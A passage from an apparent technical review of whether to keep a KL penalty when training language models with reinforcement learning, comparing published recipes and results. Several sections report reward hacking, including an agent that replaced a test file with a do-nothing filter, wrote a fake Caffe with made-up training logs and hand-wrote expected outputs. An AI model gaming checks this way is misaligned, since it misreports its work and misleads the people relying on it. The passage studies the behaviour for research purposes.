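The risk is greatest with a learned reward model, because changing the reference does not change which text the reward model scores reliably. DeepSeek limited this risk by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, after finding that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the original checkpoint and regularly measure the sequence-level KL from it. Scoring a few hundred fresh responses every 50 or 100 steps is enough to show a trend, and the original model needs to be in memory only while it scores them. k1 is a better estimator than k3 at the distances a run with many resets can reach. Held-out tests at the same checkpoints show whether the extra drift is still improving the model.

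## Removing the penalty: the reasons given in reasoning RL

Several teams that trained reasoning models in 2025 set β to zero from the first step. Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, dropped the KL term from GRPO when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the same month, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO without a penalty, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen models of four sizes using PPO without one. Mistral AI also left the penalty out of its first reasoning model, citing all three papers in *Magistral* (2025).

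| Recipe | Reason for removing the penalty | Test of the removal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (DAPO) | Long reasoning can take the policy far from the starting model, so the restriction is unnecessary | None |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues (Dr. GRPO) | A rule-based checker stays accurate wherever the policy goes, and dropping the reference saves memory and computation | None, β is 0 throughout |
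| Hu and colleagues (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | The penalty slows training, uses computation and needs tuning | Two sets of training curves, without the coefficients |
| *Magistral* | The policy diverges anyway, so the reference model isn't worth its cost | A remark that a penalty hindered training, without figures |

### How much the papers tested

DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. Yu and colleagues list the score after each of five changes, such as widening the clipping range and filtering out prompts that the policy always or never solves. Removing the KL term is not one of the five, so their results don't show what it contributed. It is also unclear whether the 30% baseline still had the penalty.

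Mistral writes that a KL penalty mainly hindered training, and calls this consistent with DAPO. But DAPO argues for removing the penalty without reporting an experiment that tests it. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that removing the term could improve performance, and cite Open-Reasoner-Zero. Most of the experimental support in these four papers therefore comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero.

One experiment compared training runs of a 7B model with different combinations of a KL term in the loss and a KL penalty in the reward. The run with neither had the highest average score on two mathematics tests and a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses lengthened the most. In another experiment, with a Llama 3.1 model that had already been trained on worked solutions, the best run again had no KL loss.

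Hu and colleagues don't give the coefficients, so their curves show only that some penalties did harm. A coefficient such as 0.001 might have made no difference. If the code summed the penalty over tokens, its presence in the reward might also have directly slowed the growth in length.

These papers show that a run can succeed without the penalty. The 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's model trained from the same base, which scored 47.0%. The two recipes differ in too many other ways to attribute the faster training to removing the penalty.

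The models also kept their general abilities. The 32B model rose from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU and from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, though part of the second gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. Magistral Medium scored about the same before and after training on following instructions (86.8% and 87.4%) and on calling external functions (87.2% and 87.4%). Neither team reports a matching run with a penalty, which might have done better or worse.

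### Is a checker safe to optimise?

Liu, Chen and colleagues give the clearest argument. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the model scores accurately. A program that compares a final answer with the known one applies the same rule to any text, so the penalty isn't needed for this purpose. Ackermann and colleagues' results on school mathematics fit this argument, since the penalty helped only when a language model graded the answers.

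The argument fails when the checker accepts wrong answers. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model for Indian entrance examinations using a checker that accepts a numerical answer within 1% of the correct one, or within 0.01 if that is larger. If the correct answer to a counting problem is 150, then 151 also earns full reward. If the correct answer is 0.005, the policy can earn full reward by answering 0.

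Test suites for code have larger gaps, because a program can pass the available tests without solving the problem, for example by handling only the cases they cover or returning stored outputs for specific inputs. Mistral ran each program on 20 tests. When existing solutions mostly agreed on an output but none matched the expected one, it assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common result. If those solutions shared a mistake, a program that made the same mistake would pass the altered test and be rewarded.

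Training without a KL penalty can reinforce such exploits quickly. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), which trains with DAPO's objective, notes that the higher upper clipping limit allows a large update when the model finds a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test. The update is just as large when the program passes the tests but still contains the bug.

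A small penalty would do little to stop this, however. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. At the reverse-KL optimum, the exploit's odds are $10^{-6}\exp(1/\beta)$, so keeping it below half of all responses requires a β above 0.072. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalty might delay the exploit but could not prevent it, so fixing the checker is a far better defence.

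The penalty also limits drift in everything the checker doesn't score. In Mistral's early experiments, responses mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which has no effect on a score based only on the final answer. To prevent this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language.

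Rastogi and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded accuracy alone, because their model often gave the answer with too little explanation for a student. They multiplied the reward by a format score that depends on the length of the final explanation and its share of the whole output. The model can easily raise this score by padding the explanation. A correct response with 1,000 characters of reasoning and 200 of explanation gets a reward of 0.33, and padding the explanation to 500 characters raises this to 1.

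A KL penalty discourages unwanted changes without anyone having to list them first, but it also discourages useful ones. Neither team tested whether a penalty would have prevented these problems. The argument from Liu, Chen and colleagues doesn't cover runs that mix checked answers with scores from a reward model.

### Does long reasoning need a large distance?

Yu and colleagues argue that a policy learning long reasoning can move far from its starting model, so restricting the distance is unnecessary. That a policy can move far doesn't show that it needs to. The smallest divergence that raises the pass rate on a question from $p$ to $q$ is

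$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Reinforcement learning raised Mistral's average score on AIME 2024 from 26.8% to 73.6%. For a single question with those pass rates, the formula gives only 0.47 nats.

A policy with so little KL divergence would write like the starting model, except that successful attempts would come up more often. A network can't predict at the first token which attempts will succeed. It has to learn to work differently, such as by writing longer solutions and checking them, and this takes far more divergence. A drift of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats.

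If the code sums the penalty over the response, 100 nats gives a penalty of 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 4 at β = 0.04, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The argument is therefore strong against copying a coefficient from short chat responses, but weak against using any positive coefficient. R1-Zero learned long reasoning with β = 0.001 and regular reference resets, and reached 71.0% on AIME 2024. Magistral Medium, which started from a different base model, reached 73.6% without a penalty.

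Mistral says that the policy diverges substantially despite the KL penalty, and that the penalty hinders training. Both can be true, because a penalised policy keeps moving for as long as each extra nat of divergence raises the reward by more than β. The penalty can therefore slow the divergence without preventing it from becoming large. Mistral doesn't give KL values measured with and without the penalty, which would show how much it slowed divergence.

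### What the reference model costs

A reference model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, at two bytes per parameter. The policy's weights, gradients and optimiser state take around 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, with the usual mixed-precision setup and the Adam optimiser. The reference model therefore adds about an eighth to the memory for model state. Split across eight GPUs, it takes 1.75 GB on each, and the code can move it to CPU memory when it isn't scoring responses.

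The reference model's forward pass over each response also takes time. It requires about two operations per parameter per token, so a 7B model needs $5.6\times10^{13}$ operations for a 4,000-token response, which takes 0.14 seconds on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step (64 for each of 128 prompts), so responses of this length would add 19 GPU-minutes to each step.

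The policy's forward and backward passes take about three times as long as the reference's pass. Generation usually takes even longer, because the policy produces tokens one at a time, whereas the reference processes a finished response in parallel. Removing the reference therefore saves perhaps a tenth of the running time in a large run.

Limited memory can still be a reason to remove the penalty on a small machine. Rastogi and colleagues say they dropped the KL term because the policy and reference together exceeded the memory of their two H100 GPUs. Their model, GPT-OSS-20B, has 21 billion parameters, so a second copy in 16-bit precision would take 42 GB.

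But they probably didn't need a second copy of the model. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices that adjust their output. Training changed only 32 million parameters, 0.15% of the total. Switching those matrices off turns the policy back into the starting model, so one copy of the weights could have served as both, with an extra forward pass. Saving memory is a much stronger reason to remove the penalty when training changes every weight.

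Removing the penalty also leaves the developer with fewer settings to choose, because it no longer needs an estimator, a placement or a schedule. Other settings may need more attention, however. Mistral found that the upper clipping limit needed careful tuning and adjusted it between 1.26 and 1.28 during training to keep entropy steady. It had also tried a KL penalty towards a moving average of the policy's own weights, but found it simpler to change the clipping limit by hand. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a better example of simplification, because it used plain PPO with the standard clipping range and no entropy bonus.

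### Relaxing the penalty on uncertain tokens

A developer can also keep the penalty and weaken it only where the policy most needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (*Ignore the KL Penalty!*, 2025) tried this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that learned to add numbers step by step. They first trained it on numbers of up to $N$ digits, then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

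Most of the mistakes that mattered came at a few tokens, which the paper calls critical tokens. When the model reached the extra digit, it tended to continue as though the number were shorter, and one wrong token there made the answer wrong. The starting model was also noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Their method multiplies the penalty at each token by a measure of the starting model's certainty:

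$$J^{\kappa}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad J=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy and κ is an exponent the developer chooses. Suppose there are 20 possible characters. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two of them, $J$ is 0.77. If it gives one character 99.9% and another the rest, $J$ is 0.997. With κ = 10, the weights are 0.07 and 0.97, so the penalty almost disappears at the uncertain token and barely changes at the other.

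Vassoyan and colleagues tested the weighted penalty on a model that had been trained on numbers of up to seven digits and had to learn to add eight-digit ones. The model did much better than it did with the ordinary penalty. The probability of the right choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, while it often fell back to its starting value with the ordinary one.

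This experiment compares two penalties, rather than a penalty with none as the paper's title suggests. It also uses a tiny model on a task with a fixed layout. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help where the starting model is confident and wrong, because it applies the penalty there at nearly full strength. Still, the experiment is a fairly good answer to the argument from distance. A reasoning model may need to change a lot at some tokens, but that isn't a reason to remove the penalty at every token.

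### What limits the updates instead

Later recipes kept β at zero. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were also trained without a penalty for diverging from the starting model. These recipes instead restrain the policy by comparing it with the policy that generated the batch.

Clipping is the older form of this restraint. Newer methods also deal with a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. IcePop leaves a token out of the update if the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside a set range. DPPO decides which tokens to leave out using an estimate of the divergence between the two policies instead of the ratio for the sampled token.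 Both prevent updates based on samples that no longer represent the current policy.

Like clipping, these two methods don't limit how far the model can move from the starting model, because each new batch resets the point of comparison. For normal distributions of equal variance, 1,000 steps of 0.001 nats each leave the model 1,000 nats from the start if they all go in the same direction, and about 1 nat away if the directions are random.

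Open-Reasoner-Zero constrained the policy even less. Hu and colleagues made one policy update per batch, so the importance ratio was 1 whenever they calculated the gradient, and clipping had no effect. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ limited the size of each update, but nothing in the objective limited how far the policy could move in total. The run still stayed stable, which is better evidence against needing a penalty than any of the runs that relied on clipping.

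### Recipes that kept a penalty

Some recipes seem to have inherited the penalty from GRPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) followed DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on a range of open base models and kept the KL term. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) trained a small vision-language model for 1,500 steps with β = 0.04, the same value as *DeepSeekMath*. It capped responses at 700 tokens, so the argument about long reasoning hardly applies, since a drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to only 7 nats over a full-length response.

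Other teams kept the KL penalty. DeepSeek and NVIDIA used small coefficients and reset the reference model to keep runs of thousands of steps stable. In 2026, Kakkar and colleagues used a penalty early in training to slow the loss of entropy in their SQL models. Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty stabilised asynchronous training.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses a penalty against diversity collapse, in which a policy loses most of its variety of answers, and replaces the reverse KL with other divergences. One is the forward KL. A developer can generate and score the reference's responses for it once before training, so the reference model need not stay in memory. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with an equal mixture of the two:

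$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\pi_{\rm ref}+\pi}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\pi_{\rm ref}+\pi}{2}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the mixture of the two policies gives every response at least half the probability that either policy does. A penalty on whole responses would therefore be at most 0.69β, however far the policy moved. This bound stops the penalty from growing out of control on long responses, but it also weakens the pull between the two policies once they have little in common.

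*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps a KL term but measures it from a moving average of the policy's weights, an idea Mistral tried and set aside. If each update keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the new weights, the reference trails the policy by about 100 updates. The policy can move any distance from the starting model if it moves slowly enough, which gives it the room that long reasoning is said to need. But the average takes as much memory as a fixed reference and doesn't permanently protect the starting model's behaviour.

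## What changes in a run without the penalty

A model that trains well at β = 0 didn't need the penalty, but finding out what the penalty would have changed requires two runs of the same recipe that differ only in β. Few teams have published such pairs, and most of those that did measured little besides accuracy.

### Accuracy

When a reliable program checks the answers, removing a small penalty makes little difference. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three KL coefficients. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@256 is the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

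| Test | Pass@1, β = 0 | Pass@1, β = 0.0005 | Pass@1, β = 0.001 | Pass@256, β = 0 | Pass@256, β = 0.0005 | Pass@256, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| Olympiad | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

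Pass@1 falls on all five tests as β rises, by a total of 0.9 to 1.6 points on each. These results are weaker evidence than five separate experiments because the tests all score the same three settings, so one lucky run at β = 0 could produce the whole pattern. The method also learns mainly by lowering the probability of wrong answers, which, according to the paper, makes it less dependent on the penalty than GRPO or PPO.

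*iGRPO* (2026), another variant, compared β = 0 with several small coefficients and found that the penalty brought marginal gains. It uses β = 0 anyway because the training code is simpler. The two papers report small effects of opposite sign, so I would treat the effect of coefficients of 0.001 or less as zero until someone repeats the runs with several seeds.

The drawback of larger coefficients is clearer. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.04 with 0.001. The smaller value scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four groups of tests and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. No run set β to zero, so the results support reducing the penalty rather than removing it.

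All of this assumes that training improves the model. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model moves through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. It succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, but only 15.0% after single-turn GRPO at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01. The model also became worse at stopping at the right time. Again there was no run at β = 0, but the trend suggests that one would have done even worse. The penalty helped here only because training was making the model worse, and the penalty kept it closer to where it started.

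### Stability in long agent runs

*TMAX* (2026), by Ivison, Yin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, describes a recipe for training agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The researchers tried a small KL penalty and decided against it.

The 14,600 training tasks include repairing software, processing data and setting up servers, and each has an automatic test. An agent can make up to 64 tool calls per task, and many tasks take 20 turns or more. Each training step used 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks. Most runs lasted 500 steps, with generation and training running asynchronously.

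Runs without a KL penalty often collapsed after about 300 steps. Instability increased beyond 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the final recipe sets the KL coefficient β to 0.

That comparison takes up one sentence of the paper. Ivison and colleagues don't give the coefficient, a training curve or a test score for the penalised runs. Readers therefore can't tell how much the penalty reduced the reward, or whether a coefficient ten times smaller would have kept most of the benefit.

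They dealt with the instability in other ways. They replaced GRPO with DPPO, the masking method described earlier, and computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which brought the probabilities from generation and training closer together. They also found that training was steadier with 32 attempts per task than with 8. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, argues that these long runs break because the model drifts from the policy that generated the samples, not because it drifts from the starting model. A penalty towards the starting model limits the harmful kind of drift only indirectly.

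These are the scores before and after training with β = 0, in per cent, on two sets of command-line tasks:

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite, before | Terminal-Bench Lite, after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before | Terminal-Bench 2.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 5.7 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31.8 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.9 | 57.2 | 16.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.8 | 68.6 | 40.5 | 44.9 |

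On the older Terminal-Bench 2.0, the trained 9B model scores 27.2% in the first version of the paper and 33.0% in a revised version, up from about 21% before training in both. Because these gains come from the whole recipe, they show that β = 0 can work for such agents but don't show that it is better than keeping the penalty.

The choice makes more sense given that Ivison and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one as the final model. If a run climbs quickly and collapses at step 350, the checkpoint from step 300 is still good, so the run loses only the training that would have followed. Lower reward throughout the run would affect every checkpoint. The lost training may still matter, since they expect longer stable runs to produce much better models.

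Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs were unstable without a penalty. *AGPO* mentions a noticeable decline when training continues for hundreds of steps at β = 0, though zero was still its best setting in practice.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its GRPO baseline collapses at β = 0 when the reward comes only at the end of an attempt. The models train from scratch without a reference model, and the penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the batch. The result therefore belongs with the evidence on clipping and DPPO rather than on penalties toward a reference model.

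### Drift and forgetting

A common worry about β = 0 is that the model will lose earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

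The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Even so, scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of programming problems, hardly changed as the models learned the new task. Models trained with fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on the older benchmarks fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

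Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting follows the KL between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. They trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones, then tested how well it still recognised clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Lambert's lecture repeats this figure, but for the language models R² was 0.71, a strong relationship that leaves more room for other causes.

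Two more methods, tested on the chemistry questions, help explain why reinforcement learning drifts less. The first sampled answers from the current policy and trained only on the correct ones, with no push away from wrong answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. The second pushed away from wrong answers but used examples from elsewhere, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. So the benefit comes from training on the model's own samples.

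The earlier example, with a wrong answer at probability 0.6 and two correct ones at 0.3 and 0.1, shows why. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives the two correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This distribution is $-\log 0.4=0.92$ nats from the starting model, the smallest distance possible for a policy that is always right. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses the rarer answer would also produce a policy that is always right, but it would end at $-\log 0.1=2.30$ nats, two and a half times as far.

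This means that a run with β = 0 can still forget little. The penalty may nonetheless help against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' main comparisons don't test this, since they have no penalised run, and a long run may move much further from its starting model than theirs did. If forgetting grows with the KL, anything that lets the KL grow risks more forgetting.

How much a penalty could reduce a policy's KL divergence from the reference model depends on how close that divergence already is to the minimum needed for the same reward. A policy that learns long reasoning may end up far from the reference model, partly because it has to work differently. The rest of the divergence may be drift that doesn't increase the reward. A penalty would help only with that drift, and nobody has measured how large it is.

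Drift doesn't always keep growing at β = 0. In the OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert considers healthy, the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes, while the reward kept rising. TMax's 9B model also improved outside its training tasks. Its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems when it could use the terminal. These gains on related tasks don't show that the model kept its unrelated abilities, though, and neither run has a matching run with the penalty for comparison.

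The direction of the KL might matter a little to a developer who wants a penalty mainly to prevent forgetting. In the digit experiment, the forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse KL (R² of 0.96 against 0.93). GRPO's k3 in the loss restrains a token-level forward KL, so the "wrong" divergence may be reasonable for this purpose. The gap is too small, and the experiment too simple, to choose an estimator on that basis.

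### Entropy and variety

A policy can stay close to its starting point and still lose variety. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. In the example, that policy would have the 0.75 and 0.25 split, which a tiny penalty would also produce. But ordinary gradient steps may not meet those conditions.

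Suppose the policy has one logit for each of the three answers and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no sampling noise. The gradient for a correct answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[R]}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the total probability of a correct answer. The commoner correct answer starts with three times the probability, so its logit rises three times as fast, and the gap between the two keeps widening. By the time the pass rate reaches about 98.5%, the split between the correct answers is roughly 95 to 5.

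This loss barely changes the KL. The policy is then 0.98 nats from the starting model, while the nearest policy with the same pass rate is 0.83 nats from it. A run can therefore stay close to its starting model, as *RL's Razor* predicts, and still lose most of its variety. A penalty would slowly pull the split back towards 75 to 25, but at a small β the pull is weak and sampling noise can overwhelm it. This may partly explain why GX-Chen and colleagues saw their models settle on one of two equally good numbers at a range of coefficients.

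Measured entropy seems to fall faster without a penalty, as it did in Kakkar and colleagues' SQL runs, but those were just one pair of runs on one small model.

Pass@256 would fall if a policy could no longer solve some problems. In the *AGPO* table it is about the same at all three coefficients, and the average over the five tests is 0.4 points higher at β = 0 than at 0.001, so the penalty preserved no extra coverage there. But pass@256 counts a problem as solved however the model solves it. In the example with three answers, moving from a 75/25 split to 95/5 wouldn't lower it. Measuring variety would require counting different solutions, which none of these comparisons at β = 0 does.

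The penalty can also hinder one kind of variety, namely behaviour the starting model rarely shows. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models they trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but if it has failed twice, a hammer is more likely to work. They controlled how often the training text showed that switch, then ran GRPO without a penalty.

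The model can learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. Near the boundary, most runs learned the switch for all nine rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of successful groups over the whole run, calculated from the starting model's probabilities, was about 35. With a strong KL penalty, runs needed about one and a half times as many for the same chance.

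If one attempt in a thousand makes the switch and wins, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing one. Reaching 35 successful groups then takes about 2,200 groups without the penalty, and the penalised run would need about 3,300. Between successes, the penalty pulls the new behaviour back towards its original low frequency, so successes have to come more often to outweigh it.

However, removing the penalty doesn't help a model learn behaviour that is too rare in the training text. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, no run learned it on the normal budget, and training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. A penalty would probably slow that loss. The largest of these models has 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words, so the factor of 1.5 is unlikely to carry over to a real language model, although the mechanism might.

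### Exploiting the reward

With a learned reward, removing the penalty can ruin a model. The classic case is Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model, which ended up writing gibberish. It also happened recently in Ackermann and colleagues' school mathematics runs, which used a model as judge.

The result was milder in an earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of Low-rank Adaptation on the Performance, Efficiency, and Regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023), where removing the KL penalty did not hurt performance on AlpacaFarm. The study trained LLaMA 7B with PPO against a learned reward, but it used LoRA and trained only about 0.2% of the parameters, which may have limited the policy enough without a penalty. A run can also stop before the exploitation gets bad. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty added nothing at a given KL, which suggests that the danger at β = 0 is that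 the policy drifts too far, and that saved checkpoints give some protection.

Programs that check answers are harder to fool, but TMax shows that models trained with them and without a penalty still learn to try. In a light check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ivison and colleagues found shortcuts in the trained 9B model but not in the starting model. On one task, the trained model replaced a file used by the tests with a filter that did nothing. On another, it was supposed to train an image classifier with a program called Caffe, but it wrote a fake version of Caffe and made up the training logs.

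These attempts all scored zero. In most of them, the model wrote that it was simplifying a task that had become too hard, and it did not mention deceiving the checker. The revised paper adds a more deliberate case, in which the model found that the files it needed were gone, reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state, and decided to write the expected result by hand.

Training evidently brought out these shortcuts, but nobody ran the same check on a model trained with a penalty. Based on the earlier calculation for rare exploits, a small coefficient would probably have made little difference.

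### Readability and language mixing

People sometimes blame the missing penalty when a reasoning model mixes languages or writes reasoning that nobody can follow. This is plausible because the penalty also restrains text that the checker doesn't score, and Mistral's early runs without a penalty mixed languages.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero also mixed languages, even though it trained with a KL penalty. The penalty was evidently too weak to prevent this, with β = 0.001 and a reference model that was reset regularly. In both cases the developers turned to a reward for using one language.

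In the satellite-image study, however, training was less stable with the larger penalty. At β = 0.04, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, then returned to normal, while training at 0.001 stayed steady. This may have happened because k3, when used in the loss, puts a large weight on tokens that the policy has made rare, but the paper doesn't test this. None of these studies measures language mixing or readability in runs that differ only in β and include β = 0, so the effect of removing the penalty on either is unknown.

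### The evidence by outcome

| Outcome | Change when β goes to zero | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliable checker | Little change from a small β; often higher than with a large β | Moderate. Several comparisons agree, but many are single runs |
| Accuracy, when training makes the model worse | Probably lower | Weak. *Where to Look* compares two coefficients but has no run at zero |
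| Stability | Worse in long or asynchronous runs | Moderate. Shah and colleagues tested it directly; Ivison and colleagues give one sentence without figures |
| Forgetting | Unknown. Runs at zero can forget little | Good evidence that forgetting follows the KL, but no matched run with a penalty |
| Entropy | Falls faster | Weak. One pair of runs, with a decaying penalty |
| Problems solved in 256 attempts | No clear change | Weak. One model and one variant of GRPO |
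| Variety among correct solutions | Probably lower | Theory and toy examples only |
| Learning rare behaviour | Easier | Moderate for small puzzle models, untested on large ones |
| Exploiting a learned reward | Worse, unless something else limits the policy | Strong for the direction, with one exception under LoRA |
| Exploiting a checker | Unknown | Individual cases from TMax, with no penalised run |
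| Readability and language mixing | Unknown | No controlled test. Mixing occurs with and without a penalty |

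## Checking that the penalty works as intended

A masking mistake or a wrong setting can make a KL penalty fail without causing an error. The reward may still rise, and the logged KL may look reasonable. Checks on a small batch catch most of these mistakes within minutes.

### Before training

At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so every token's log-ratio should be zero, and so should the KL estimates k1, k2 and k3. Rounding can cause tiny differences if the two copies run at different precisions. A larger difference suggests that dropout is on, that the code loaded the wrong reference checkpoint, or that it scores the two models at different temperatures.

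Sampling at a given temperature divides the logits by that temperature before the softmax, and the scoring code has to do the same for both the policy and the reference. The default temperature in TRL's PPO trainer is 0.7, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. If the code scores the policy at 0.7 but the reference at 1, it will report a divergence even before training, when the two models are identical. For example, if the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy will appear to give them 0.96 and 0.04, a divergence of 0.024 nats. Over 1,000 such tokens, the reported divergence would be 24 nats.

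Comparing the policy with an identical reference can't reveal masking mistakes, because both models also assign the same probabilities to prompt and padding tokens. Testing the masks requires a policy that differs from the reference, such as a fine-tuned version of it. The summed k1 of a response should be the same whether the code scores it alone or in a padded batch. If the code counts padding as zeros in an average, the reported KL per token for a 100-token response padded to 512 positions is only about a fifth of the true value.

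Prompt tokens and tool outputs need masking too, because the policy didn't generate them. The end-of-sequence token is easy to mask by mistake. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends reusing it as the padding token for models that lack one, so a mask that removes every copy also removes the one the policy generated to end its response. Masking by response length avoids this.

The reference model should also stay fixed. A developer can save its log-probabilities on a few texts before training, then recompute them 100 steps later and compare. They should change only after a deliberate reset. If a developer using LoRA forgets to switch the adapters off when computing the reference log-probabilities, the KL is exactly zero for the whole run and there is no penalty.

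### Negative KL readings

Because k1 is negative on many individual samples, a batch average can fall below zero by chance. In Schulman's example with a true KL of 0.005 nats, k1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 256 samples has a standard error of 0.006 and is negative about 21% of the time. When the true KL is 0.5 nats, the standard error is 0.06, so the true value is eight standard errors above zero.

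Occasional negative averages are therefore normal in the first few steps. Ten in a row would be less than a one-in-a-million event even at 0.005 nats, and a clearly negative average later in the run points to a bug. (Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the standard error should come from the averages for each prompt.)

If the samples come from some other distribution $\mu$, the average of k1 is

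$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

When $\mu=\pi$, the second term is zero, so the average can't be negative. If the average stays negative, the samples come from a distribution that is closer to the reference than to the policy as the code computes it.

Truncated sampling can make the KL estimate negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Top-k sampling, for example, picks only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the reference gives its two most likely tokens a probability of 0.45 each. The policy learns to give them 0.2 each and spreads the other 0.6 thinly over thousands of tokens that the sampler never picks. The text doesn't change, but k1 is now $\log(0.2/0.45)=-0.81$ on every sampled token. With the penalty in the reward and β = 0.05, a response of 50 tokens gets a bonus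 of about 2.0. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug may be much easier for a policy than learning the real task.

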